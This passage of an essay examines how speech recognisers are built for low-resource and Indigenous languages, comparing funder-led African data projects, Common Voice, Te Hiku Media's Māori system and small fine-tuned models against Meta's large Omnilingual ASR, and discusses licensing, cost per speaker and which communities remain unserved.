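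The choice of licence is surprising given who was involved. Chijioke Okorie, who co-wrote *Swivuriso*, helped to design the NOODL licence, which sets different terms for rich countries. Vukosi Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI, which wrote the similar Esethu licence. Lilian Wanzare led both the Kenyan collection and the first dataset released under NOODL. Marivate and colleagues say they chose CC BY out of "a desire for openness", but that the choice "underscores the shortcomings of standard licenses" for African languages. A village with one grant application is unlikely to insist on the alternative licences, given that the people behind them did not use them for their own largest datasets.

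According to its datasheet, Common Voice (2026) releases its English recordings under CC0 but forbids users to identify the speakers or reshare the dataset. This ban may not bind anyone who gets a copy elsewhere. Mozilla Foundation's *Common Voice* acknowledges that some communities have concerns about "radically open licenses" and describes a project to develop other forms of governance with African language communities.

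In a 2022 presentation, Te Hiku compared putting data in Common Voice with taking artefacts and putting them in museums in the eighteenth century. The comparison is unfair to Common Voice's volunteers, who chose to give their voices and knew that Mozilla would publish them. It better describes a community's loss of control. A community has even less chance of getting its recordings back than of getting a carving back, because nobody knows how many copies of the recordings exist.

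### Why the money goes to languages with millions of speakers

According to Keren and colleagues, African Next Voices aims to collect speech in up to twenty of Africa's "most spoken languages". Of its five Kenyan languages, Maasai has the fewest speakers, about 2.1 million. Google's *WAXAL* started with 27 African languages that together have over 100 million speakers, an average of about four million each.

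The main reason is arithmetic:

cost per speaker = (hours of speech × cost per hour) / number of speakers

If $2.2 million paid for 9,000 hours, each hour cost about $244, and 500 hours cost about $122,000. For Kikuyu, with 8.15 million speakers, that is 1.5 cents per speaker. For Ikema, with about 1,300 speakers in southern Japan, the same 500 hours would cost $94 per speaker. The true costs were higher because other funders contributed, but this hardly changes the comparison. A foundation that wants to help as many people as possible with a fixed budget will choose Kikuyu.

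Widely spoken languages also suit the services that funders have in mind. The Kenyan team planned to devote 40% of its recordings to food and farming, and a spoken advice line is easier to sustain with a million farmers than with a hundred. Universities are also more likely to employ linguists who know these languages, and speakers have more text to read aloud.

Funders can also fairly say that the market has neglected large languages as well as small ones. Semafor cites a report in *Nature* that ChatGPT recognised only 10% to 20% of requests written in Hausa, which has more than 90 million speakers. Hausa needed funding that the market had not provided, and a grant that helps tens of millions of people is hardly a waste.

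But the first recordings in a language are worth much more than later ones. Marivate and colleagues trained Whisper on different amounts of speech in each South African language. The table shows the word error rates for two of these languages.

| Hours of training speech | isiXhosa | Tshivenda |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.6% | 17.6% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 13.9% |
| 250 | 24.2% | 14.0% |

The last hundred hours did not improve the Tshivenda recogniser and improved the isiXhosa one only slightly. Kenya has just over 60 languages, more than 50 of which have no public digital resources, and 3,005 hours would have provided about 50 hours for each of 60 languages. That project would have been much harder, because each language needs its own recruiters, transcribers and spelling rules, and some of the smallest may not have enough willing speakers. A recogniser with a 40% error rate is also a poor basis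 for a health line. Still, a funder could stop at 150 hours for each large language and spend the rest on languages that no company is likely to serve.

Common Voice comes closer to this because volunteers can propose a language. According to Common Voice's *Release live* for version 26.0, the fastest-growing collections in 2026 included Laz, Abaza and Ormuri. Ormuri has only a few thousand speakers, in Pakistan and Afghanistan. But growth depends on people with spare time. The whole release added 598 hours of read speech, a fifth of what the paid Kenyan project collected, and only 28.7 hours of spontaneous speech.

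### How Te Hiku Media built its own

Te Hiku Media already had its elders' support and its radio archive when it asked Māori speakers to record sentences for a recogniser. MIT Technology Review reports that they recorded more than 300 hours in ten days. Few companies could have matched that, because the station had spent nearly thirty years earning the speakers' trust.

Leoni and colleagues report that the station later moved from Mozilla's software to a newer NVIDIA design and increased its training material from about 400 hours to 5,000. The word error rate fell from 27% to 10% on a test the station designed. Cleary (2024), in *Future-proofing te reo with data science*, attributes a figure of 92% accuracy to Time magazine, which is close to the station's own result if accuracy means the share of words transcribed correctly. Both figures describe the kinds of Māori speech the station cares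 about, so they are not directly comparable with Meta's averages. Cleary also calls the system the first to recognise any Indigenous language, but American research teams had already built a recogniser for Guarani in IARPA's Babel programme.

Local control let the station choose which faults to fix. In interviews, the recogniser tended to miss the second speaker and resume when the first speaker returned. This mattered to the station because it broadcasts interviews, but an average error rate might have hidden the problem. The station's language specialists made an hour-long test from radio news items, each with a presenter and two interview clips. The engineers then joined recordings of different people so that the model would learn from more changes of speaker.

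The jobs stayed local too. Nine of the eleven people on the data science project were Indigenous. The tribal groups connected to the station appoint its board, and the computers are in Kaitāia, the small northern town where the station is based.

This independence was expensive. By 2022, Te Hiku reported "$15M in funding", without naming the currency or the source. Most of it was probably public money, since the New Zealand government had awarded Te Hiku's Papa Reo project about NZ$13 million over seven years. The $15 million comes to about $79 for each of the roughly 190,000 people who can hold a conversation in Māori. The recogniser alone cost less, because the money also paid for a synthetic voice, a pronunciation tool and other research. Still, the contrast with 1.5 cents for Kikuyu shows that foundations usually choose languages on a very different basis.

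The station also depends on outsiders. Its designs came from Mozilla and NVIDIA, and it bought its graphics processors at half price through an NVIDIA programme for start-ups. It gives up much less control this way than it would by handing over the recordings, because neither company can decide who uses the recogniser. Its dependence on public funding is more worrying. If that ended, the station would still own everything but might not be able to pay the engineers who keep the recogniser running.

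### Communities without a radio archive

FLAIR (First Languages AI Reality) is trying something similar with far fewer speakers. The project, led by Caroline and Michael Running Wolf from Simon Fraser University in Canada, works with the Gwich'in and Kwakwaka'wakw in Canada, the Makah in the United States and the Yawanawá in Brazil. Each community develops a language curriculum, then collects recordings with matching text, and only then trains speech technology on them. As of October 2026, SFU News still described speech recognition as a later step.

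This order is sensible because the curriculum is useful even if the recogniser never works, but the communities have to wait. Caroline Running Wolf says that some communities have five speakers left, or no first-language speakers. A project there may have to train its model on old tapes and recordings of learners, whose pronunciation may differ from the elders'.

The Ikema recogniser mainly helps linguists. Taguchi and colleagues, whose work received American research funding, had only 6.33 hours of speech, mostly from one man. The two people who transcribed faster with its drafts were both non-native speakers. Ikema speakers cannot yet rely on it to dictate a message, because it gets more than 60% of words wrong.

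Even accurate output would not suit everyone. Ikema speakers more often write with Japanese characters than with Latin letters, but the version that writes Japanese characters is less accurate, and some speakers find its spelling hard to read. Taguchi and colleagues say they don't want to impose the spelling on anyone. The project is good by most standards, because the speakers consented and the researchers worked closely with them, but it had too little speech from too few speakers to produce a recogniser for everyday use.

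### Small models that a community can run itself

One result from Meta makes local control look much more practical. Keren and colleagues took 11 languages with five to ten hours of transcribed speech and trained separate models for each, with 300 million, 1 billion or 3 billion parameters. They compared these models with the 7-billion-parameter Omnilingual recogniser. The table gives character error rates for five of the 11 languages.

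| Language | Tuned model, 300 million parameters | Best tuned model of any size | Omnilingual ASR, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Fulfulde | 16.4% | 14.4% | 26.8% |
| Ahlon (Togo) | 18.8% | 15.3% | 24.3% |
| Upper Sorbian (Germany) | 2.9% | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| Luxembourgish | 9.9% | 7.1% | 6.1% |
| Võro (Estonia) | 7.2% | 5.1% | 4.0% |

The smallest tuned models made fewer errors than the large model in six of the 11 languages, though two of those differences were so small that they are better described as ties. Choosing the best tuned model of any size raises the count to seven. In Nigerian Fulfulde and Ahlon, a model less than a twentieth the size of the large one made far fewer errors. In Võro, the large model made fewer errors than every tuned model.

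The reason for the different results is unclear. The large model may do well in Võro and Luxembourgish because it has learned from plenty of Estonian and German, which are closely related to them. But the small model did better in Upper Sorbian, which is related to Polish and Czech. A community would have to try both models to find out which works better for its language.

Training one of the small models costs roughly $100, the current price of renting 32 graphics processors for an hour. The small models are also easy to run. Taguchi and colleagues' Ikema recogniser, which is about the same size, takes up 1.2 gigabytes, so it can run inside a linguist's transcription software without an internet connection. It was more accurate than the two larger models they tried.

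A community needs about ten hours of transcribed speech to tune its own recogniser, which is also the least that Meta asks of its partners. The community could download Meta's model, train it further on a rented or borrowed machine, and keep both the recordings and the tuned model. This is the best argument for open weights, because a community can benefit from Meta's 4.3 million hours of audio without adding its own.

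The tuned models were trained and tested on recordings from the same collections, so they may do worse on a noisy interview or an unfamiliar voice. Somebody also has to do the tuning, and a community with fluent elders and ten hours of transcripts may have nobody who has ever trained a model. A university or a larger institution such as Te Hiku could tune models for several communities and give each one its own finished model, which would cost far less than giving every language a data science team.

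### Speakers whom none of these arrangements serve

Speakers of unwritten languages gain nothing from any of the three approaches. Meta requires an established writing system, the African projects need transcripts, and Te Hiku relies on an agreed Māori spelling. An unwritten language could still have useful speech technology, such as a tool that finds a spoken word in recordings by matching its sound. But companies and funders know how to measure recognisers, which must produce text.

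Very small communities lose because they have too few speakers to share the work or attract funding. If five people still speak a language, producing ten hours of transcribed speech would take each of them two hours of recording and up to 80 hours of typing, and some may be ill or unable to write the language. No company will find a market there, and a foundation that chooses projects by number of speakers will fund other languages.

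People whose own government is hostile to them have little to gain from these arrangements either. They can't easily set up a radio station, and a public grant may come from the authorities they fear. The Kenyan project needed a national research permit. Such permits are a reasonable safeguard in most places, but a hostile state could use them to block the work or find out who is taking part. Anyone can download a company's open model without a permit, including the police. Such a community may do best to keep its recordings offline, and to tune a small model only if someone it trusts can do the work.

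Speakers of less common dialects can also lose, even if their language has a recogniser. The Kenyan team favoured dialects used on the radio and in the news because more listeners understand them. This is a practical use of a limited budget, but speakers of other dialects again have to adapt.

For a community with only a few elders, passing on the language is the most urgent task. An hour of an elder's time may be better spent talking with a learner while a phone records them than reading sentences into an app. The learner gets a lesson straight away, and the family keeps a recording that somebody can transcribe later.
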